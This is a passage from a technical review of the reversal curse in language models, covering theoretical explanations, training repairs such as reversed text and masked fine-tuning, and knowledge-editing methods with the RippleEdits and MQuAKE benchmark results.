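Here ε can be as small as we like, provided the vectors have enough dimensions. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a millionth of its initial value, the loss on the reversed pair will still be at least 87% of its initial value. The proof needs very many dimensions, but in experiments the effect appeared with far fewer.

The second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. Zhu, Huang and colleagues assume that the weights start at zero, which is close to how real training starts. They show that the model's prediction then depends only on the first entity's row in a weight matrix. Training on "A → B" raises the entry for B in A's row. If B never comes first in a training sentence, B's row stays at zero. So the probability of B after "A →" approaches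 1, while the probability of A after "B ←" never rises above a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

The proof doesn't really support the conclusion that seeing other facts in both orders cannot help a model to reverse a new one, because the models it covers have no way to use such examples. The first has no symbol for the relation. In the second, the arrow is the last token of the input, and it has no effect on the prediction because the set-up does not let that token attend to itself. A model that ignores the difference between → and ← could not learn that one is the inverse of the other, whatever its loss.

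Two further results partly address these limitations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* analyses a one-layer transformer in which the relation does affect the prediction, and represents the inverse relation as the negative of the original relation's vector. After training on forward facts, the model still scores the correct reverse answer no higher than other answers, unless the training data also includes statements of the form "A is A". Zhu, Huang and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten runs, it did no better than uniform guessing on the 60 pairs in the untrained order, and the corresponding weights stayed close to zero.

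The same analysis applies to chains of facts. If the one-layer model learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences, its probabilities for B given A and for C given B both approach 1. But when asked what A indirectly leads to, without first writing out B, it gives C no more probability than a uniform guess would. The small matrix shows why if we store both facts as M = b aᵀ + c bᵀ, where c is a third perpendicular vector. Then Ma = b, so the input A gives B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. Reaching C requires applying the matrix again, since Mb = c. A model that writes out B before answering gets this second application, because B is then part of its input. This is one reason *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, can help. The theorem covers only one layer, though, and a deeper network could in principle look up B in an early layer and C in a later one.

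### The order of prediction

Kitouni and colleagues see the reversal curse as a special case of a broader failure. The probability of a text can be split into a product of predictions in many ways, called *factorizations*. Two tokens have two factorizations, p(A) × p(B given A) and p(B) × p(A given B), and ten tokens have more than 3.6 million. A consistent model would give a text the same probability under every factorization. Next-token training fits only one of them, and a model has the *factorization curse* if its probability for the text changes under another.

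Factorization explains more than failures with pairs of names. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not name a person from six attributes because the biographies gave the name first. Factorization also explains why training on text with all its tokens reversed doesn't help. That would teach the model to predict "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but the reversed question requires the two names to swap places while each still reads forwards. When Kitouni and colleagues tested this with invented keys and values, adding token-reversed text left backward accuracy at 0%.

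But a reversed question changes the text itself, not just the order in which its tokens are predicted. Jeon and colleagues point out that filling the gap in "___ is B" and in "B is ___" are different tasks, even though the answer to both is A. They prove that, in a one-layer model that learns by filling gaps, training on the first task strengthens a weight from B to A, which the second task can reuse. Next-token training on "A is B" does not strengthen that weight.

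The direction in which a model stores a fact comes from the order of the training text, because the loss formula doesn't favor left-to-right over right-to-left. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on fully reversed text learned about as well as ordinary ones. We should expect a model trained this way to store facts in one direction too, but the opposite one.

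### Models that have seen many reversals

The next-token loss explains quite well why a model fails to reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. It also fits the finding that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, where they don't have to recall A from B.

The "myopic" gradient that Berglund and colleagues describe doesn't explain why models fail to learn a general rule for reversing facts. Such a rule should reduce the training loss if the text states many facts in both orders, because the model could then use one statement of a fact to predict the other. Berglund and colleagues accept that a model with this gradient could learn, over many examples, to store facts symmetrically, but this usually doesn't happen. Coda-Forno and colleagues used 40,000 statements that gave every fact about 1,000 entities in both directions, and held out only 200 of the reversed statements. A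 next-token model trained from scratch on the rest scored close to 0% on those 200. In *RECALL* (2025), a model trained on examples of reversal also scored 0 on new ones.

In at least one exception, standard transformers learned to reverse new facts. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained them on pairs of inverse facts and represented each entity by a single learned vector instead of a multi-token name. The models' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, in which different entities could share a first or last token, accuracy fell to 0.0%. They suspect that transformers struggle to bind an entity's representation as a subject to its representation as an answer.

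So a model trained to predict the second entity from the first can sometimes learn to reverse the fact too. This may happen through changes to the vectors a and b, which the matrix example kept fixed. If training can also change b, learning to predict B from A will move b towards whatever the network computes from A. If the network also uses b when B is the input, b now carries some information about A.

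This can't be the whole answer either, because the 24-layer model of Zhu, Huang and colleagues also had one token per entity and still failed at reversal. Wang and Sun used thousands of entities, trained for three million steps and reported the best result from any point in training, so the amount of data or the length of training may matter as much as how the model represents the entities.

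## Training methods that restore reversal and what they change inside the model

Next-token training on "A is B" never trains a model to predict A from B, so the obvious repair is to add that prediction to its training. Researchers have done this by reversing the text and by hiding words for the model to fill in. They have also restored some reversal without training on the missing prediction. A model that answers correctly in both directions may still have learned them separately, and we can't tell from its answers alone whether it did.

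### Reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. The backward text works like a second language. If the original sentence names Tom Cruise before his mother, the backward version names his mother first. The model still predicts from left to right on both versions, and what it learns from the backward text has to carry over to questions written in the normal word order.

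Whether training on reversed text restores reversal depends on where we cut the text. Reversing a sentence word by word also reverses the names inside it. Entity-preserving reversal keeps each name intact and reverses everything around it. A simpler variant cuts the text into segments of random length and reverses their order. On a test with made-up names, ordinary training scored 0% in the reverse direction. Word-by-word reversal raised this to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, while entity-preserving reversal reached 100% for both. Random-segment reversal also reached 100%, provided the segments could be as long as the names.

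Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities. On name-first facts, reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 89.7% with entity-preserving reversal and to 99.0% with random-segment reversal. On description-first facts, only random-segment reversal helped much, raising reverse accuracy from 4% to 70%. The answers to those reverse questions are long descriptions, and entity-preserving reversal scrambles their word order because it keeps only names intact.

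They also repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment. Entity-preserving reversal raised accuracy at naming a person given all six attributes from 0% to about 98%, but accuracy given only a birth date stayed at about zero. In a reversed biography, the name comes after the attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Reverse training therefore seems to teach the particular predictions that the reversed text contains, and the model can still fail on a question that needs a slightly different prediction.

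Gains on real facts were smaller. The team trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens in both directions, and another on two trillion ordinary tokens. Given a parent's name and ten attempts to name their celebrity child, the first model succeeded 10.4% of the time and the second 3.9%. The method did little harm to other abilities. A model trained with random segments averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the model trained on twice as much distinct text.

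### Filling in hidden words

*Masked language modelling* hides some of the words in a text and trains a model to restore them using the words on both sides. Since it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B, the model practises predicting each from the other. Lv and colleagues found that filling in blanks helped GLM models. They also adapted the method to Llama, an ordinary next-token model, by letting each position draw on later words during fine-tuning. Reverse accuracy on name-first facts rose from 0% to about 70%. On description-first facts, the right answer became more probable, but the models produced it hardly more often. Lv and colleagues suspect that earlier training had led the models to expect many descriptions for each name, making it hard to settle on one.

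*Masked diffusion models* learn to fill in hidden words, and their training hides anything from a few words to nearly all of them. They generate text the same way, starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. They are much less common than next-token models, but some are now fairly large. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one with 8 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two earlier ones, LLaDA and Dream, on the one-order facts that their next-token models had failed to reverse. When tested in reverse, the two scored between 44% and 54% on parent-child facts. On the T-REx facts, LLaDA scored 81.5% and Dream 35.0%. Dream started out as a next-token model, which may explain its weaker result.

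Jeon and colleagues' one-layer proof, mentioned earlier, explains how filling the gap in "___ is B" can help with "B is ___". In their model, B's contribution to the score of A at the gap is

α × Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is how much the gap attends to B. If word position affects only attention, as in most current designs, Y(A, B) is the same in both sentences, and the model can use it as long as the gap still attends to B when B is on the other side.

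Jeon and colleagues tested this theory by changing how a small model represents position. Reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences was 11.5% with absolute positions, which alter the word vectors; 43.1% with RoPE, the most common method today, which rotates the vectors used to compute attention; and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a term for distance to the attention score. This ranking fits the theory, though it comes from an artificial task with no real relations to invert. They acknowledge that they have not explained how a model learns which relation is the inverse of which, or when a reversal is invalid.

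The two sentences share only the link from B to A. The link from A to B is a different number, Y(B, A), which masked training raises when it hides B. In terms of the small matrix that stored "A is B" as b aᵀ, masking adds the second term, a bᵀ.

### Masked fine-tuning of ordinary models

An ordinary model can get much the same benefit without changes to its architecture. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reproduce each text from a prompt containing a copy with between 5% and 95% of its tokens masked. The model still predicts one token at a time from left to right. But if the text is "A is B" and the masked copy is "___ is B", B is already in the context when the model predicts A.

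The table gives reverse scores for facts the models learned in fine-tuning. Each score measures how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response. The first four rows are for a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The Wikipedia articles are about events of 2025.

| Training | Name-first facts | Description-first facts | Biographies | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one wording | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
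| Ordinary, paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Reversed text | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Masked fine-tuning, one wording | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA (masked diffusion), one wording | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

Paraphrases raised forward scores on the three sets of invented facts above 90% but hardly affected the reverse scores. When Pan and colleagues used paraphrases that also reordered the information in the Wikipedia articles, the reverse score rose to 62.8%. When they replaced the blanked-out copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. So the benefit comes from the words left visible in the copy, and not just from more varied text in front of the answer.

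Reversed text did far worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments than in Golovneva and colleagues'. Pan and colleagues seem to have used it without paraphrases, which may partly explain the gap. Masked fine-tuning roughly doubles the computation per training step, because each text appears twice, but it needs fewer steps. It does worst on biographies, where the model has to name a person from three attributes.

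### One shared entry or two

Reversed text and masking both make the model practise predicting A from B. This is enough to explain why they work, and they may do nothing more than add the missing link. Correct answers in both directions can rest on *one shared entry*, which the model uses whichever name it starts from, or on *two separate entries*, one for each direction. The club secretary with two card files can tell you which town a member lives in and which members live in a given town. So can a secretary with one file and a good way of searching it. We can't tell them apart by asking such questions until a member moves house. (Whether two entries make a role fragmentary is a further question.)

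Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared entry in models in which masking had restored reversal. They compared masked language modelling with Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning, on facts that the training text stated in only one order. The last column repeats the scores from training that never masked the source entity (the A in "A is B").

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
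|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

If learning "A is B" automatically gave the model a fact it could use in both directions, the last column would show some reverse accuracy. In the opposite test, a masked language model had to restore A and the relation but never B. It then scored 0% on the forward question, even though B had been visible in every training example. The models seem to learn to produce only what they had to produce in training.

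The repaired models, however, had learned more than a loose association between two names. The link they had learned was sensitive to the relation and its direction, as a link in an inferential role should be. For example, one training sentence was "femp are more dangerous than glon". A model that had merely linked the two words should have completed "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp", but the repaired models never made that mistake on questions of this kind.

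Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the feed-forward layers, which seem to work as key-value stores. They recorded the activity pattern just before the model answered the forward and reverse questions. Averaged over 20 facts, the two patterns were far apart. In the masked language model, the pattern for a fact's reverse was about as far from the forward pattern as the pattern for an unrelated fact was.

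Two patterns can be far apart and still be systematically related. In older systems that represent words as vectors, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If a model reversed facts by a general operation, the step from a fact to its reverse might be recognisable too. To test this, the team subtracted the pattern for each reversed fact from the pattern for the original, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs, to identify which differences came from true reversals. For masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For masked language modelling, it mostly misclassified reversals as pairs of facts about the same source entity.

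They conclude that both methods behave as if they store two entries. They add that their probe detects only linear structure, so they cannot rule out a systematic nonlinear mapping from a fact to its reverse.

There are other reasons for caution. The 0% scores show that a model has to practise predicting A, but practising both predictions might be what it takes to form a shared entry. The model is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, so its activity patterns would differ even if both answers drew on the same entry. A shared entry could also easily go unnoticed, since a typical input activates hundreds of entries in a layer. The evidence favours two entries, mainly because nothing in it requires a shared one.

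### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* describes a repair that adds statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, and the repair never trains the model to predict A from B's name.

A matrix of scores for one couple shows how identity statements could help. The fact "Alice's husband is Bob" gives the answer Bob a score of 1 when the input is Alice. The identity statements give each name a score of 1 when the input is that name. None of these statements determines x, the score of the answer Alice when the input is Bob.

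| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 1 | x |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | 1 |

The proof relies on a known tendency of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. When a layer computes its matrix as the product of two others, training drifts towards the matrix with the smallest *nuclear norm* (the sum of its singular values) that still fits the data. This favours matrices made of few terms. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm of the matrix above is

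√(4 + (1 − x)²)

This quantity is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. So the matrix that minimizes it while storing the forward fact and the identities also stores the reverse. Without the identity statements, the minimizing matrix contains only the forward fact, and x is 0. The actual proof covers many couples and includes the relations, and it likewise shows that the link from each husband to his own wife ends up stronger than his links to the other candidates.

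The method is fragile in real language models. Trained with plain identity statements, the small Llama-3.2 model still never learned to reverse its 100 random couples, and it began answering about 60% of questions about a man's wife with the man's own name. A reworded training set stated six times that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, and once each that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. With this wording, reverse accuracy rose to nearly 50%, and the result was similar for parents and children. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long.

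The rewording makes the result less surprising. If the model resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob, then training it on the statement that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice is close to training the reverse prediction without Bob's name. The rewording also makes Alice a prediction target, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found to be necessary.

Even so, this is better evidence for sharing than anything from masking. When x is 1, the small matrix equals (a + b)(a + b)ᵀ, a single term that either name activates and that supports both names as answers. This term is literally one shared entry, so the relation word has to determine which of the two names the model gives. However, the calculation covers only one couple. The experimenters confirmed the predicted weights in a one-layer model, but for Llama they measured only its answers, about half of which were wrong.

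### The binding hypothesis

Wang and Sun criticize reversed text and masking for leaving the two directions as separate pieces of knowledge. They trace the reversal curse to the *binding problem*, the question of how a brain or a network combines information from different places into a single concept. They suggest that transformers fail at this in two ways.

One failure is inconsistency between a model's representations of the same entity. The model represents Bob in its lower layers when it reads his name, and in its upper layers when Bob is the answer. Ordinary training does not make the two representations match, so what the model learns about Bob as an answer may be unavailable when he is the subject of a question.

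The other is entanglement. Similar names activate overlapping sets of units, so an update meant for one person also affects another. If a and b are the representations of two people, and α and β are the activations that produce them, one training step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where η is the step size and L the loss. The first term is the intended change. The second comes from b, and it disappears only if the two sets of activations don't overlap.

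To test the first idea, Wang and Sun built a model based on a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It predicts the representation that its own lower layers form from Bob's name, rather than the tokens of the name. The representation of Bob as the answer therefore has to match the representation of Bob as the subject. This model learned to reverse many facts it had seen in only one direction, whereas ordinary transformers had scored 0.0% on the same task with two-token names. It did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared each first and last name, as we would expect from entanglement.

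Wang and Sun then gave the model a *memory layer*, which activates only a few of a very large number of units, so different names rarely activate the same ones. This improved the results considerably, more than ordinary layers with about the same number of weights did. Adding the memory layer to a standard transformer did not help, so they regard inconsistency as the main obstacle.

The new design also helped with inferences beyond reversal. Wang and Sun trained it on statements such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", then asked for values that it could calculate only through several additions. To solve these problems, the model must assign 8 to Z, for example, and then use that result as a premise. On problems with up to about 6,500 facts, the new design outperformed two leading models of 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their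 prompts. Standard transformers failed. This is a small example of inferential integration in the weights, and it suggests that reversal also matters for other kinds of inference.

The method relied heavily on help from its designers, as Wang and Sun acknowledge. The designers had to know in advance where in the network the concepts would form. The memory layer also assumes that every name belongs to exactly one thing, and it would get in the way if one person had two names.

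The design gives each entity a single representation, but the model could still store a fact separately in each direction, using different weights to get from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Alice. However, Wang and Sun tested the model on reversed facts it had never been trained on, so learning the forward fact must have helped to create the reverse link. Learning the two directions independently would explain the results from masking, but it can't explain this result. The two links may still be able to change separately once they exist. We could test this by teaching a repaired model that Alice has divorced Bob and married Carl, and then asking it who Bob's wife is.

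## Editing one fact and testing what follows from it

Teaching a model that Alice has divorced Bob and married Carl would be an example of knowledge editing. Researchers have made thousands of such changes to ordinary language models and then asked about other facts that should have changed too. With a good editing method, the model nearly always gives the new answer when asked about the edited fact directly, but it does much worse on questions about what follows from that fact.

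### How ROME changes a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from Meng and colleagues, changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer. In their main example, they edit a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looks for a suitable layer to edit, using *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run records every vector the model computes from "The Space Needle is in downtown" before it predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one of the recorded vectors, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by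 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the contribution of feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points and that of attention layers at 1.6.

ROME next finds a key for the subject. It treats W, the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, as a store that maps keys to values. The key is the pattern of activity that a name produces inside the layer, and the value is the layer's output. To get the Space Needle's key, k*, Meng and colleagues run the model on 50 short random texts that end in the name and average this activity at the name's last token.

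To get a value for the new object, they then search for an output vector, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's real output. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the landmark as the same kind of thing.

Finally, they write the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

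Λ is the difference between the output we want and the output we have, scaled so that multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that many other keys share. The change is called "rank one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

The small matrix from earlier shows what such an edit leaves alone. Let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for Alice, Bob and Carl, and suppose the matrix stores Alice and Bob's marriage in both directions:

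M = b aᵀ + a bᵀ

With vectors this simple we can ignore C. To marry Alice to Carl, we set k* = a and v* = c. Since Ma = b, Λ is c − b, and the edited matrix is

M + (c − b)aᵀ = c aᵀ + a bᵀ

After the edit, the output for Alice's husband is Carl, but the output for Bob's wife is still Alice, and the input Carl produces no answer. The output for Bob would also stay the same if a single entry had supported both directions, because the edit only affects inputs that overlap with Alice's key. So a ROME edit can't show whether a model stored a fact once or twice. A model that fails a reversed question after the edit may have had a working two-way link before it.

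By the usual measures, ROME works very well. Meng and colleagues tested it by inserting false facts, and counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, 99.9% of edits succeeded, as did 99.1% of tests with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true object was more probable than the new one in 78.9% of tests, down from 83.0% before editing.

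Edits also affect the text a model generates freely. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit doesn't imply this, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models will generate plausible new claims that have no basis.

### Other ways of editing

MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, so it can edit many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient from fine-tuning into a more targeted weight change. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) describes AlphaEdit as building on MEMIT but restricting the change to directions that leave the outputs for a collection of existing keys unchanged. Plain fine-tuning runs gradient descent on the new statement, sometimes in a single layer and with a limit on how far the weights can move.

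These editing methods are all designed to change the model's answer to one question and its rewordings while leaving unrelated answers alone. They don't specify what else would have to be true if the new answer were true.

### One edit to Prince's family

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts that are related to an edit but don't just reword it. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark has six kinds of test, which I paraphrase here as questions, though the models had to complete sentences.

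| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
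| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity check that the edit has not damaged other facts, while the other four tests check that answers depending on the edited fact have changed too. The logical generalisation example is a reversal, because "sibling" is symmetric. Other logical tests use rules that link different relations, such as the rule that your mother's other children are your siblings. Both compositionality tests are two-hop questions. The profession question names Prince and requires a further fact about Carminowe. The Paisley Park question does not mention Prince, who is its bridge entity.

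The edits include 2,000 true facts that had recently entered the database Wikidata and 2,000 false ones, half about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, all within two hops of the edited fact. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand, and all made sense.

An edited model could fail these tests simply because the edit hadn't worked, or because the model had never known what Carminowe did for a living. Cohen and colleagues therefore kept only the edits after which the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and only the test questions for which it had shown the relevant knowledge before the edit. With GPT-J, this left about a third of the questions about recent and randomly chosen facts, and 76% of those about popular subjects.

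Weight edits averaged between 38% and 66% over the six tests, depending on the model, the editor and the set of facts. These averages overstate how well the editors spread a change to related facts. MEMIT averaged 49.6% on GPT-2 XL with popular subjects, but that includes 100% on both the alias and preservation tests. The same edits scored 45.2% and 21.2% on the two compositionality tests, and 6.7% on logical generalisation.

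Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. This is good evidence that an edit applies to more than one name for its subject, but weak evidence about inference, since answering a question about Prince Roger Nelson's sibling requires only the edited fact itself. Accuracy on logical generalisation varied much more. For ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% on random facts but 5.5% on popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. ROME did better on larger models across a range of 345 million to 20 billion weights.

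### The same fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and instead asking the model, before the test question, to imagine that the new fact was true. This method got the best overall results, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion). On popular subjects, LLaMA's logical generalisation score was 22.0% with ROME and 57.2% with the fact in the prompt.

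So LLaMA could draw many of the inferences that it failed to draw after a weight edit. Even with the prompt, GPT-3 averaged only 31.0% on logical questions about popular subjects, though it averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% on the three sets of facts. The researchers examined 100 of its responses to logical questions and found that it declined to answer 49% of the time, compared with 28% for LLaMA. GPT-3's low score may therefore partly reflect a tendency to decline questions based on an invented premise.

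If a weight edit had no effect on a consequence of the edited fact, the model should still give its old answer about that consequence. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each combination of model and editing method into three types.

| Model | Where the new fact was | Old answer | No real answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong or unrelated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Weights (ROME) | 27% | 31% | 42% |
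| GPT-2 XL | Prompt | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | Weights (ROME) | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | Prompt | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | Weights (ROME) | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | Prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

In every row, at least 68% of the failures were new answers that were wrong or evasive. In these cases, the edit affected the related fact in some way, either damaging it or leaving the model without an answer. Only a minority of the failures fit the common description of an edited model as one that retains the old consequences.

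The sample seems to cover all six tests. On preservation and relation specificity, the old answer is correct, so giving it can't be a failure. Old answers may therefore be more common among failures on the other four tests than the table shows.

### Chains of two to four facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer inferences in *MQuAKE*. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. In one chain, Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. They then made two edits, changing the creator of WALL-E to James Watt and the location of the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The test question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The right answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. To infer it, the model must also use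 the unedited fact that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and the researchers counted a success if the edited model got any of them right. These are the results for GPT-J when they edited the facts for one question at a time:

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chained question | Chained question with chain of thought |
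|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before any editing (first row), GPT-J could recall every fact separately but answered only 40.5% of the chained questions, so we shouldn't expect an edited model to get close to 100%. If facts written by MEMIT were as useful as facts learned in ordinary training, we might expect a score of about 37% (91.3% of 40.5%), but the actual score was 7.0%. The fine-tuning result is less informative because fine-tuning often failed to install the edits.

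Chain of thought raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%, still only half the unedited model's score. Vicuna's score similarly fell from 30.2% to 6.9% after ROME edits, even though the model, which has 7 billion weights, recalled 99.7% of the edited facts.

Scores on MQuAKE are lower than the compositionality scores in RippleEdits partly because MQuAKE did not exclude failed edits or limit the questions to those the model could answer beforehand. Some chains also contain as many as four edits. But both benchmarks show a large gap between stating a new fact and using it.

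Zhong and colleagues then tested their own method, MeLLo, which stores the edits as text outside the model. It prompts the model to split a question into steps, answer each one tentatively and check each answer against the stored edits. MeLLo did much better than the weight editors. Like the prompt method in RippleEdits, it supplies the new premise as text when an answer depends on it.

### Asking for the reverse of an edited fact

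*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark that tests whether a model edited with a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. Models edited with most existing methods had serious difficulty with the reversed questions. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped somewhat, but the edit lasts only while the fact stays in the prompt, and prompt length is limited.

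ROME's failure here is expected because its edits attach the new value to the subject's key, and a reversed question contains a different name instead of the subject's.

Masked diffusion models can reverse many of the facts they learn in training, but they can still fail to reverse an edited fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates two requirements for reversal. The model must be able to represent the reverse prediction, and the question must activate the weights that the edit changed. An edit fitted to one key can fail the second requirement even when the model meets the first. The paper's method, Multi-View Edit, installs keys from both sides of the statement, which amounts to making a second edit for the reverse direction.

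### Editors of 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 and GPT-J are very old models, and editing methods have improved a good deal since 2023, mostly at limiting damage. Park and colleagues designed SUIT to restrict the key and the value to the directions most relevant to the edit. They made 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, in batches of 100, and required the model to produce the new answer in full. SUIT succeeded on 99.7% of the edits and preserved 74.2% of the answers about similar subjects, compared with 97.3% and 31.0% for AlphaEdit.

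Their results on RippleEdits are much less impressive. They made 100 edits about popular subjects, and give the scores as proportions:

| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.188 | 0.256 | 0.000 | 0.131 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.210 | 0.482 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SUIT | 0.257 | 0.497 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

AlphaEdit scored 0.000 on Compositionality II, the test with questions like the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records. This result supports only tentative conclusions, because all three editors got exactly the same score, while MEMIT had scored 21.2% on this test with the much older GPT-2 XL. With only 100 edits, there may have been few suitable questions of this kind.

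The logical generalisation scores are easier to trust because another team found similar ones. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested four editing methods on Llama 3, also with popular subjects. Logical generalisation ranged from 18.6% to 23.7%, although the edited models gave the new answer to the direct question at least 98.8% of the time. A much smaller Qwen model (1.5 billion weights) scored between 16.5% and 22.3%, so the larger model had little or no advantage on this test.

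The models may have failed because they lacked the facts that link an edit to its consequences. If we change Alice's father, for example, a model can't infer who her mother is unless it has also learned whom the new father married. Dong and colleagues tested this with MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT. When they kept only questions whose linking fact Llama 3 could already recall, MEMIT-Merge scored 19.5%, almost the same as its 19.3% on the full set. Stating the linking fact in the prompt raised logical generalisation to 33.1%, and raised the combined score on the compositionality tests from 33.2% to 68.4%. Some of that gain may come from copying, since the linking fact often contains the answer.

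ChainEdit takes a more direct approach, adding the consequences of an edit as further edits. It collects rules from Wikidata, such as the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, and prompts a language model to judge whether each rule generally holds. When an edit changes Alice's father, ChainEdit queries the model for the new father's spouse and writes that person in as Alice's mother, together with the original edit. This raised logical generalisation on Llama 3 to between 58.7% and 65.7%. The repair is useful, but the gain comes from the added edits, so it does not show that a single edit spreads to related facts. Training on reversed text has the same limitation, because it does not show that a model can infer the reverse of a fact it learned in the forward direction.

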